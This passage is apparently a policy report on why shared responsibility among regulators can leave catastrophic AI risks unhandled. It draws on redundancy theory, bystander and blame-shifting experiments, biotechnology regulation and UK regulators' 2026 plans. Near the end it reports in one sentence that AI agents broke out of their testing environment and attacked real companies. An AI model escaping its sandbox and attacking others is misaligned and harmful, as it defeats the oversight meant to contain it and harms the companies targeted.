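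Common-mode error is a fault that disables every component at once. Sagan used the example of jet engines, and assumed that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight and the plane can fly on any one engine, the chance of losing the plane falls from 1% with one engine to 0.8% with two, but rises to 1.2% with three, because the third engine's risk of destroying the others outweighs its benefit as a spare. An extra engine can therefore be dangerous in itself, whereas a blind spot limits the value of an extra monitor. An extra guard is dangerous in the same way if he works for the attackers, and an extra AI regulator could be if it poorly protects its copy of a model or its test results.

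Social shirking is the loss of reliability that results from diffusion of responsibility. Sagan noted that the technical literature on safety rarely examined it.

Overcompensation occurs when extra protection encourages people to take greater risks. Sagan's main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather weakened a rubber seal and its backup, and both failed. Four managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The case shows that a backup can give false reassurance, but other accounts blame pressure to launch or a culture that had come to accept known defects, so that reassurance may not have been the main cause.

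Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation and supported two of them. In an earlier conference version, simulated managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, but have limited capacity to supervise them. As the force grows, attackers can more easily place people inside it. Security rises at first, then falls before it reaches the target, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards. When the managers expanded supervision along with the force, this decline disappeared.

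Shirking alone wasted effort but did not reduce security. It also made the common-mode problem worse by prompting more hiring. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but managers opened more risky facilities whenever security looked good, which left the system more exposed to infiltration.

Ghaffarzadegan's result on shirking depends on the assumption that guards never become less than 55% effective, so twice the necessary number still provide 110% of the necessary strength. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a formal model whose conclusion includes no such floor, and there free-riding can make a system with more backup less reliable. Neither model contains measurements of how real guards or agencies behave.

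Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made the lack of data central to his reply. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by some fraction. If guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the assumptions give these chances of stopping an attack:

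| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three columns include shirking, but only the first ends in collapse. Bunn added that adding guards may make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight, and also has enough people to follow a rule that nobody handles a critical task alone. He proposed measuring the effect through mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. Governments could adapt this by sending several AI regulators a simulated incident and recording which ones respond.

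John Carroll's reply, *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), distinguished how engineers design a system from how people operate it. A design rests on assumptions that may not hold in daily work, so he wanted organisations to maintain accountability and learn from experience as well as add technical safeguards. In another response, summarised by Ghaffarzadegan, George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. The same doubt applies to AI institutes that can test a model but cannot restrict it.

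### When every body must agree

Some decisions need the consent of several bodies. If five must approve an order to suspend a dangerous model, and each independently approves with probability 0.9, the order goes ahead 59% of the time (0.9^5). With ten bodies, the figure is 35%. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky used this kind of calculation in their study of a federal programme in Oakland, California, to explain why policies that need many approvals so often fail.

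A rule that lets any one body act reverses the problem, because one mistaken regulator can then halt a safe model. Suppose that each of five bodies supports a necessary order 90% of the time and an unnecessary one 10% of the time:

| Who must support the order | Chance of a necessary order | Chance of an unnecessary order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.999% | 41% |
| Any two | 99.95% | 8% |
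| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring two supporters blocks most mistaken orders and almost no necessary ones. The 59% figure for unanimous approval is probably an underestimate for real agencies, which often rely on the same evidence and follow one another's lead. If all five bodies always agreed, they would approve a necessary order 90% of the time. Shared judgement therefore helps joint approval, though it weakens backup. If each body that refused reconsidered once with the same odds, the chance of unanimous approval would rise from 59% to 95%, though perhaps too late to stop an AI agent already loose on a network.

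### How real agencies differ

Real agencies have different costs. A cybersecurity agency, for example, can read an AI developer's logs at lower cost than an energy regulator can. If everyone knows this, the agency with the lowest cost may act first, as Archetti notes, which makes neglect less likely. But Myatt and Wallace found in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* that a relatively high-cost player can end up being the one who acts. If no leader emerges and two bodies are in the mixed equilibrium, the second body's chance of staying passive equals the first body's c/L. Cutting the first body's cost therefore makes the second more likely to act without changing the first's own chance of acting.

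Agencies can also talk to each other. Diekmann thought the game had a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only if players could communicate freely. Talking should make neglect less likely if one agency clearly commits to acting. If the agencies only exchange information, each may become more confident that another is handling the matter. They can also wait to see whether anyone acts, so a problem may be dealt with late rather than never.

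The model's third unrealistic assumption is that nobody punishes inaction. A parliament that penalises every agency that could have acted raises L, and *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* recommends making failure more damaging. Doubling L in the example with five bodies cuts the chance of inaction from 5.6% to 2.4%. The penalty may have to be close to certain. In the laboratory experiment in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (2016), larger groups did no better unless punishment was almost guaranteed.

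Politics can also discourage agencies from acting. Courts and legislators may punish an agency for a mistaken intervention, which raises c, the cost of acting. Agencies may also share the blame for doing nothing. If five bodies divide L equally, each stands to lose only twice the cost of acting, and the chance that nobody acts rises from 5.6% to 42%. With ten bodies, each one's share of the blame is no larger than the cost of acting, so none has a reason to act first.

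## Experiments on shared responsibility and shifted blame

In the volunteer's dilemma, each regulator does less as more regulators join, and dividing the blame for failure makes neglect much more likely. Psychologists and economists have looked for similar effects in people, mostly students in laboratories. Their experiments measure how often a person acts when others could also act, and whom people punish after someone delegates a decision.

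### Who helps in an emergency

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) wanted to explain a New York Times report that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and none helped. Later researchers questioned that account, but the 1968 experiment doesn't depend on it.

Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a room and discussed the problems of college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help until his microphone cut out. Participants couldn't hear how anyone else reacted. The researchers measured whether and how quickly each participant left the room to report the seizure. The main comparison had 52 participants.

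| Bystanders, including the participant | Participants who reported before the voice stopped | Chance that at least one bystander in such a group would report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The middle column shows the bystander effect, the tendency of each person to help less when others are present. The right-hand column gives the chance that at least one person helps, using Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each person's chance of helping and n is the number of bystanders. Each person in the group of five was far less likely to help than a lone bystander, but because there were five of them, the chance that someone would help was almost the same.

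The larger number of bystanders and each one's lower chance of helping need not cancel out. If each of the five bystanders had helped with a probability of 40%, the victim's chance of getting help would have been 92%, higher than with one bystander. At 20% each, it would have been 67%, lower than with one. So each member of a group can do less while the group becomes more reliable, and an experiment that measures only individual behaviour can't show whether the victim is worse off.

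People who believed they were in smaller groups did report the seizure sooner. After forty-five seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had reported it, but none of those who believed there were five bystanders had. Most of the shortfall in reports from the five-person groups in the first minute was therefore due to delay, which could still do harm in a fast-moving AI incident.

*Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) corrected an arithmetic error in a 1981 review of more than 50 such experiments. The review had divided the sum of 24 results by 23. The corrected figures show that victims were more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander (89% against 82%) in experiments where the bystanders knew of each other but were apart. In those experiments, the victim's chance of getting help also rose with group size. Where bystanders could see or talk to each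 other, group size made no clear difference to that chance. Under both conditions, each individual was less likely to help in a larger group.

Most of the figures for separated groups come from the table's formula, which assumes that bystanders decide independently. The 1981 review calculated what real groups would do from the behaviour of single participants who heard recordings or thought others were present. But Stalder found the same pattern in three later studies of requests for help made by email or online, and two of those studies used real groups.

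Bystanders can leave helping to someone else even when they are apart. When they can see each other, they may also take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or fear looking foolish. Stalder suggested that diffusion of responsibility alone may be too weak to leave a victim without help. If the same is true of regulators, a meeting where nobody looks alarmed could do more harm than agencies not knowing what the others are doing. This is conjecture, because nobody in these experiments represented an agency.

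### Danger and crowds

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others lowered individual helping by about a third of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to moderate effect. It was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk.

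In *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006), participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to the British Psychological Society, when the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and looked dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%. The researchers' explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and feel more urgency about it.

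This explanation is only partly reassuring about catastrophic AI risk. An AI agent visibly disabling hospital computers would be an obvious danger, like the large man, but if a test result suggested that some future model might do this, officials would first have to agree that it was a warning. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect several agencies to respond during an attack than in the months before it.

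In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied 219 street-camera recordings of unstaged conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10% higher odds that someone would intervene.

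Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person became less willing to help as the crowd grew, so their results don't contradict the bystander effect. They also counted a calming gesture as an intervention, whether or not it worked, and treated everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, which would include their friends. Most of the cameras covered nightlife and business districts. The recordings are good evidence that someone in a crowd often helps, but weaker evidence that having more strangers present causes more help.

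### Whom people punish for a delegated choice

A regulator can also avoid responsibility by giving a decision to someone else. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less, and often close to nothing, when agents decided. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels bound to carry out the employer's wishes, so neither feels that the choice is theirs.

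*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied how people respond to an unfair choice when the decision-maker could have delegated it. The experiment put students in Zurich into groups of four: a decision-maker (A), a possible delegate (B) and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. The points could be split fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one for each recipient. A could choose the split or hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it. Afterwards one recipient, picked at random, could pay one point to take away up to seven from the others.

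| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to a die, which chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

When A delegated, A's punishment fell by more than two-thirds, and B received most of the punishment instead. Participants in A's position seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when recipients could not. Delegation was also the most profitable choice, earning A an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

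Political scientists call such conduct blame avoidance when officials or agencies use it to limit the blame they would face if something went wrong. Bartling and Fischbacher cite an older argument that legislators give regulatory agencies broad mandates partly to disguise their own responsibility for the consequences.

Recipients still directed some of their punishment at A when B chose the unfair split. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people assign responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In their main experiment, 39% of groups ended with the unfair split, and 40% of delegates chose it. Delegating therefore raised its probability from 39% to about 40%, and B's choice raised it from 40% to 100%. If recipients had known these figures, A's share of the responsibility under this measure would have been about 2%, but A received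 a quarter of the punishment given to A and B. The measure still predicted punishment across the experiments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or on intentions. Recipients also seem to have blamed A for not guaranteeing a fair result when A could have.

Delegating can reduce blame even when the delegate has little real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a decision-maker could take money from an intermediary who was supposed to share it with a recipient. Even when the decision-maker took all $10 and left nothing to share, an observer punished them less than if they had kept the money directly. A government does something similar when it assigns a risk to an institute that has no power to act on it. If the institute fails because it lacks authority, the public may not blame the people who withheld it.

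Having someone else announce a decision is less effective at shifting blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, a spokesperson announced a decision-maker's unfair decision. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both more often and more heavily. The increase came from how the spokesperson delivered the message, so a different messenger might have fared better.

In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, Oliver James and colleagues (2016) describe an online experiment in which about 1,000 people said how much they blamed local politicians in England for badly maintained streets. One group read that politicians managed the work themselves, another that a unit inside the local government did, and a third that a private firm did under contract. A fourth group read nothing about who managed it. Participants blamed politicians less when an internal unit managed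 the work than when politicians did, but hiring a private firm did not reduce the blame.

Delegation can therefore protect politicians from blame outside the laboratory too, though not every form does. A minister who gives AI testing to a government institute may avoid more blame than one who hires a private auditor. But street repair is familiar and its failures are easy to see, so people might judge an AI contractor differently.

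### When one refusal seems to change nothing

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) studied how people act when they believe their own choice makes no difference. In one condition, each participant chose alone between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. In another, groups of eight chose at the same time, and eight mice died if even one member took the money. Participants were significantly more likely to take the money in groups. The researchers traced much of the difference to participants' beliefs about whether they were pivotal, meaning that their own decision would change the outcome. A second experiment, which used donations to charity instead of mice, had a similar result.

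One person's refusal saved the mice only if the other seven people in the group also refused. If each of the seven had a 50% chance of refusing, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Any one person in the mouse experiment could cause the harm alone, whereas a bystander can prevent it alone. The closest parallel in AI governance is a developer that can take a risky project to whichever country will permit it. An official who expects another country to permit the project may see little reason to refuse it.

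### From people to agencies

An agency has a written mandate, whereas a bystander has only a general moral duty to help, but the agency's officials may still leave a risk to someone better placed to handle it. Darley and Latané tested a version of this by telling some participants that the other bystander was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five of these participants still reported the seizure before the victim's voice stopped, but five is a small sample, and reporting a seizure takes no medical skill. An agency that must analyse a frontier model has a better reason to wait for an expert, so the result offers at most some hope that agencies will pass on warnings outside their speciality.

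Budgets are a bigger difference between the laboratory and government. Participants could help by walking down a corridor, so the finding that a crowd usually produces one helper applies best to cheap steps that one agency can take alone, such as raising an alarm. A single volunteer isn't enough if a response needs one agency's information and another's legal power.

Bartling and Fischbacher ran their game for ten rounds with 96 participants. Recipients kept punishing mainly the delegate. With experience, people became more willing to shift blame, and delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. But the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, so nobody could get a reputation for avoiding hard decisions. Agencies deal with each other and with the same legislators for years. A legislative committee that questions the same agency every year can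 remember how often it avoided hard decisions, and might punish the habit more than the recipients did.

The tendency to punish by outcome seems the most likely of these findings to hold in government, because overseers are also people judging a decision after the event. When A delegated the choice to B, recipients took 0.24 points from A if B chose the fair split and 1.31 if B chose the unfair one, although A had made the same decision in both cases. An overseer who judges this way will rarely object when a government gives responsibility for a catastrophic risk to a body that can't control it, because in most years no catastrophe happens. By the time one does, the officials who made the arrangement may have left office.

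The bystander effect is harder to extend from individuals to agencies. It may well affect an official who reads a worrying report that 20 colleagues have also received. But whether an agency holds back because other agencies exist depends on budgets, careers and legal advice as much as on psychology, and none of these experiments measured it.

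## How agencies draw their own mandates when a new technology arrives

Most statutes predate the new technology, so officials have to decide whether their agency's mandate covers it. Scholars disagree about whether officials tend to claim new responsibilities or avoid them. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that bureaucrats try to enlarge their budgets, since pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with them. If so, several agencies should compete to regulate AI. Other scholars hold that officials avoid tasks that could bring them blame, in which case every agency may find reasons to treat AI as another agency's responsibility.

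### Territory, blame and autonomy

R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Politicians therefore keep awkward choices off the agenda, pass them to someone else, find a scapegoat or limit their own discretion, for example by linking pensions to inflation so that nobody has to vote on each change. Weaver wrote mainly about elected politicians. Regulators don't face voters, but they answer to legislators who want somebody to blame when voters are angry. The easiest way for regulators to protect themselves is to establish in advance that a risk falls outside their mandate.

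Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts blame avoidance into three strategies. Presentation means managing the argument with excuses, justifications or a change of subject. Agency, in the sense of who acts, means arranging formal responsibilities so that someone else takes the blame, as when a minister delegates a decision. Policy means choosing rules and routines that are hard to criticise, such as following a fixed protocol or not offering a risky service at all. A regulator worried about AI could describe it as a tool like any other, send the hard questions to a joint working group, or publish general guidance and approve no individual system. These actions also have legitimate purposes, so an outsider can't identify blame avoidance from the conduct alone.

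James Q. Wilson offered a way to reconcile the two expectations in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought agencies value autonomy more than size, and by autonomy he meant the freedom to do their main work without rivals or interference. Their leaders welcome tasks close to that work and resist those that would divide their supporters, require joint work with other agencies or risk embarrassment. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement, partly because he feared drug money would corrupt his agents. If Wilson is right, each regulator will claim the part of AI closest to its existing work, and none will take on risks far from what any of them already does.

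### When agencies claim a technology

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has often had to decide whether a new product is a drug, a medical device or outside its powers. Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, predicted that a regulator is most likely to announce authority over a new technology when the regulator's own reputation is at stake. This can happen when it learns how serious the harm might be, or when a rival regulator either tries to formalise its own authority or fails to do so despite an official duty. Maor traced the events that led the FDA to claim authority over gene therapy, complex laboratory-developed diagnostic tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning, and found that they supported his prediction.

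Agencies can claim authority over a new technology quickly, as the FDA did with human cloning. Around the start of 1998, Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, announced that he planned to clone a human being. Within weeks, the FDA said it already had authority over human cloning, although no federal statute mentioned the subject. The law hadn't changed, but the agency now ran a greater risk of appearing absent.

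All four of Maor's cases ended with the FDA claiming authority, so they can't show how often an agency with its reputation at stake stays silent. The FDA may also be unusual, because a less prominent agency has less to lose by not claiming authority. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* describes the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance as both the main source of its power and a constraint on it.

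The FDA also declined to regulate GloFish, aquarium fish that a company had genetically engineered to glow, in 2003. It said that nobody eats them and that it had no evidence of extra danger to the environment. In 2009 the FDA explained that its powers over animal drugs covered engineered animals in general, though it would use discretion over low-risk ones. On that reading, it had the authority in 2003 and chose not to use it. The decision fits Maor's account because the agency's reputation was hardly at stake, but the fish were also probably harmless, and either fact could explain the decision.

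Reputation seems to affect enforcement even when nobody disputes the mandate. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, measured how long two FDA divisions took to decide on warning letters to companies. Nearly all criticism of these divisions was for enforcing too little. They decided more slowly as media coverage of the FDA's consumer protection work became more positive. This is an association, and good coverage might coincide with quieter periods. Still, a regulator that nobody criticises for neglecting AI may feel similarly little urgency.

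Cooperation can threaten an agency's reputation as well as protect it. Madalina Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?* (2016) used qualitative case studies of the EU, whose agencies depend on national authorities for much of their information. She argued that national authorities cooperate when it helps them with the work they are known for, and protect their territory when a partner might take credit for that work or make them look replaceable. This affects the right to information in the four-part test of ownership, because an agency may have a reason to withhold an incident report that another agency needs.

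In *Multilevel Blame Games* (2020), Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Bernhard Zangl analysed politicians' public statements about contested EU migration policies and recorded who blamed whom. Whom politicians blamed depended on which level of government had made the policy and which carried it out, so the usual view that national politicians simply blame Brussels is incomplete. The data concern blame for decisions already taken, and a politician can blame another level without having neglected anything. Still, the findings suggest that the division of work under the EU AI Act gives each level somebody to blame.

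### Biotechnology after 1986

In 1986 the White House divided the regulation of genetic engineering among existing agencies instead of asking Congress for a new law and a new agency. Governments now face a similar choice about AI. Under the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, agencies were to regulate products according to their use, regardless of the technique used to make them. The FDA took food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture took plants that might act as pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and certain microbes. When a product fell to more than one agency, the framework called for a lead agency and coordinated reviews.

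Three US agencies regulate corn that makes its own insecticide. The Department of Agriculture oversees field trials, the EPA regulates the insecticide inside the plant, and the FDA is responsible for food safety. In 1998 the EPA approved one variety, StarLink, for animal feed only, because its insecticidal protein might cause allergies in people. Two years later a laboratory working for campaign groups found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Federal investigators found no evidence that the protein had caused the allergic reactions people reported. The EPA had set the feed-only condition and the FDA could act against food that broke it, but routine checking of the food supply had been left to the company and its customers.

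A different gap came from the wording of the law. The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants mainly on the ground that they might be plant pests. This test fitted early crops because developers usually made them with DNA from microbes that infect plants. In 2011 the company Scotts asked the department about a herbicide-resistant grass made without any such DNA. The department concluded that it had no authority over the grass under its plant-pest rules, and it declined to use its separate authority over noxious weeds.

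Agencies can also settle a boundary themselves. The FDA spent years reviewing a mosquito that the company Oxitec had engineered to reduce the wild population. It treated the insect's altered DNA as an animal drug until 2017, when it issued guidance that mosquitoes meant to control mosquito numbers were pesticides and belonged to the EPA. The new reading fitted the wording of the statutes better, and the case suggests that officials sometimes give up territory because the law assigns it to another agency.

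In 2013 and 2014, three counties in Hawaii, where seed companies grow several crops a year, tested the framework by passing ordinances on engineered crops. Kauai required large growers to disclose pesticide use and keep buffer zones, Hawaii County banned most new open-air planting, and Maui's voters approved a moratorium. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021), a chapter in a book edited by Sheila Foster and Chrystie Swiney, examines the ordinances as a case of mismatched and overlapping jurisdictions. The counties relied on environmental rights that Hawaii had added to its constitution in 1978, but federal courts struck the ordinances down, reasoning that state law implicitly preempted them. The chapter argues that the courts ignored the state constitution and treated the statutes as comprehensive when state and federal regulation both had significant gaps.

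The Hawaiian counties only partly fit Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons. They acted first, without instructions, and accepted the cost of defending themselves in court. Higher-level law blocked them from regulating, even though higher levels of government had not fully taken on the work. The gap may also have been smaller than the chapter suggests. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops on the market were less safe than conventional ones. But the counties had also worried about pesticides, and in 2018 the state legislature banned the insecticide chlorpyrifos and required reporting and some buffer zones.

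Congress could create the same kind of gap for AI. According to the opinion blog AI Central's *Passing The Buck* (2026), a draft federal bill would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The sponsors wanted to avoid fifty conflicting sets of rules but never introduced the bill. Such a law would be safest if it also gave a federal agency the duties that the states lost.

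### What British regulators claimed in 2026

The UK has made a choice similar to the one the US made in 1986. In January 2026 two ministers wrote to 19 existing regulators and asked each to publish a plan (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). The recipients ranged from the Civil Aviation Authority to Natural England, but did not include Ofcom, which regulates online safety, or the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

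The ministers' questions shaped the regulators' answers. In their template, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), the ministers suggested that regulators explain how existing rules apply to AI, make approval processes fit products that change after approval, consider releasing data, and set up "sandboxes" where companies can try products under supervision. They also asked for annual reports on how each regulator had enabled innovation and growth. They mentioned public confidence in AI's safety but did not ask who would handle a catastrophe. The Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) opens with a sentence about growth and productivity that matches the ministers' own almost word for word.

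Four regulators' statements show where they drew their boundaries:

| Regulator | AI risks it claims | Limits it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Rail and Road | Health and safety risks from digital systems on the railway, including AI | Regulated activities only; "Our role is not to regulate AI itself" |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Misuse of personal data in developing and using AI, including AI agents | Data protection law |
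| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | Risks to financial firms and to financial stability, including from frontier AI agents | Financial system; rules that do not single out AI |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Harm from AI at work and from AI in workplace machinery | Mainly workplaces where it is the enforcing authority |

The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) has the plainest disclaimer, but it still addresses safety. The regulator promised a digital safety strategy and updated guidance on railway safety law, and it expects rail companies to manage AI hazards as they manage traditional ones. The ICO (2026) promised a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents.

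Two regulators came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Breeden and Woods (2026), replying for the Bank and its regulatory arm, said they would work with the AI Security Institute to understand how frontier AI agents might threaten financial stability. They also listed the risk that AI could make a crisis spread faster through markets. The HSE described research, supported by the same institute, on AI at sites such as chemical plants where a major accident could happen. This description comes from a statement of the HSE's role, which it does not present as a reply to ministers.

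None of the four regulators claimed or expressly disclaimed responsibility for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or for the use of AI to cause mass casualties. Wilson would predict this pattern, since each regulator took the part of AI closest to its existing work. But four statements, one of them the ICO's short summary, can't represent all 19 regulators. Ministers, the police and the intelligence services also have responsibilities for terrorism and national security, so a railway regulator's silence on these risks doesn't prove that no public body is monitoring them.

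### Parliament's calls for a single regulator

Two parliamentary committees later decided that dividing responsibility for AI among existing regulators was not enough. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The committee said that existing law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, which places more responsibility on users than on designers. It focused on discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, it also warned of harms that spread beyond human control.

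In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined frontier AI further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps, including missing definitions of unacceptable harm, no mandatory incident reporting and weak controls on training and testing inside companies. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wanted a new statutory regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the requirements. This would separate scientific judgement from power over companies, but it would also spread responsibility for the risk across three bodies unless the law said who must act when the institute gives a warning.

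Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that existing regulators at a February hearing preferred a body to coordinate them. They argued that AI has so many uses that specialists in each field should regulate it. Regulators have an interest in protecting their own remits, but the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), who have no remit to protect, raised much the same objection in *AI & Human Rights*. They objected that a central body could lack specialist knowledge and apply one approach to very different industries. This objection is stronger for hospital software than for loss of control of AI, which has no established specialist regulator to displace.

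The government had accepted neither proposal by the autumn. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair that he was still examining how existing institutions should respond and had ruled nothing out. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a government committee on AI after the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them.

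### Law, money or fear of blame

The regulators had legitimate reasons to claim narrow mandates. A British regulator has only the powers that Parliament gives it, and a court can overturn what it does beyond them. The Office of Rail and Road, for example, would struggle to justify supervising an AI laboratory under railway law. In the United States, the FDA asserted authority over tobacco in 1996, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. Ministers had also asked for narrow answers. MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* describes an earlier government framework that expected regulators to apply its principles to uses of AI within their remits.

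Money is another constraint. At the February hearing, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. Regulators told the committee that the law was largely adequate for dealing with discrimination by AI and that their main difficulty was resources. But according to the same Computer Weekly report, the commission, the ICO and Ofcom had no power to refuse or approve new AI products in advance. More money would help them with discrimination cases but wouldn't let them stop a dangerous model before release.

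The law explains less of the HSE's silence. The HSE says its main statute sets goals that apply whatever the technology, and it already regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so it could plausibly claim some responsibility for the risk that AI might help someone misuse a pathogen. The ICO could likewise investigate a case in which an AI agent broke into a company's systems and copied personal data. It told the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). That statement could reflect either a confident legal opinion or a wish to avoid a rival.

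The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets, came closest to sharing blame in advance. In a letter about economic growth generally, the FCA (2026) wrote that "not all harm can be prevented" and that such trade-offs were for the whole system to decide. Hood would class this as a presentational strategy for avoiding blame. But the FCA's statement about harm is also true, and a regulator that admits a trade-off openly gives Parliament a chance to object.

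Some regulators do want more power. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. Because the commission was independent, its advice doesn't prove that the agency wanted more power. But an agency mainly afraid of blame would have had little reason to invite public scrutiny of its powers. Medical AI is close to the MHRA's existing work, so the case supports Wilson better than it supports the idea that agencies fear new tasks in general.

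An investigator could compare a regulator's public position with the legal advice it received to learn whether the law or fear of criticism kept it from claiming a wider mandate. If its lawyers thought a wider claim was sound and senior officials rejected it after discussing possible criticism, the law did not hold them back. The investigator could also check whether the regulator reads the same statute broadly for popular tasks and narrowly for dangerous ones. If the regulator's budget were the obstacle, it would be expected to take on the risk once it had the money and staff. A regulator that lacks the legal power might be expected to tell its minister so and pass on what it knows, though officials may do this privately.

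Timing offers a more practical test, because Maor found that agencies claimed authority when their reputations were at stake. The Bank replied to ministers in April 2026, and the rail regulator and the ICO published in May, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked real companies in July. The regulators' first annual reports should therefore show whether they changed their position after a public scare. If a regulator claims more authority under the same statutes and budget, its earlier restraint was at least partly a choice, but if it claims no more, the reports alone won't show why.

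## Risks that fell between financial regulators before the 2008 crisis

Outsiders seldom learn why a regulator did not act on a risk. The 2008 financial crisis is a partial exception, because official inquiries obtained the agencies' emails and memos and questioned the people who ran them. The main American inquiry, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, concluded in January 2011 that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier stressed how many agencies shared that power. Its *Financial Regulation* (2009) described a fragmented US system that had developed over 150 years and had not kept pace with markets. Fragmentation would be more likely to leave regulators without authority, or without a clear lead agency, than to explain why they did not use the authority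 they had.

### Who supervised what in 2007

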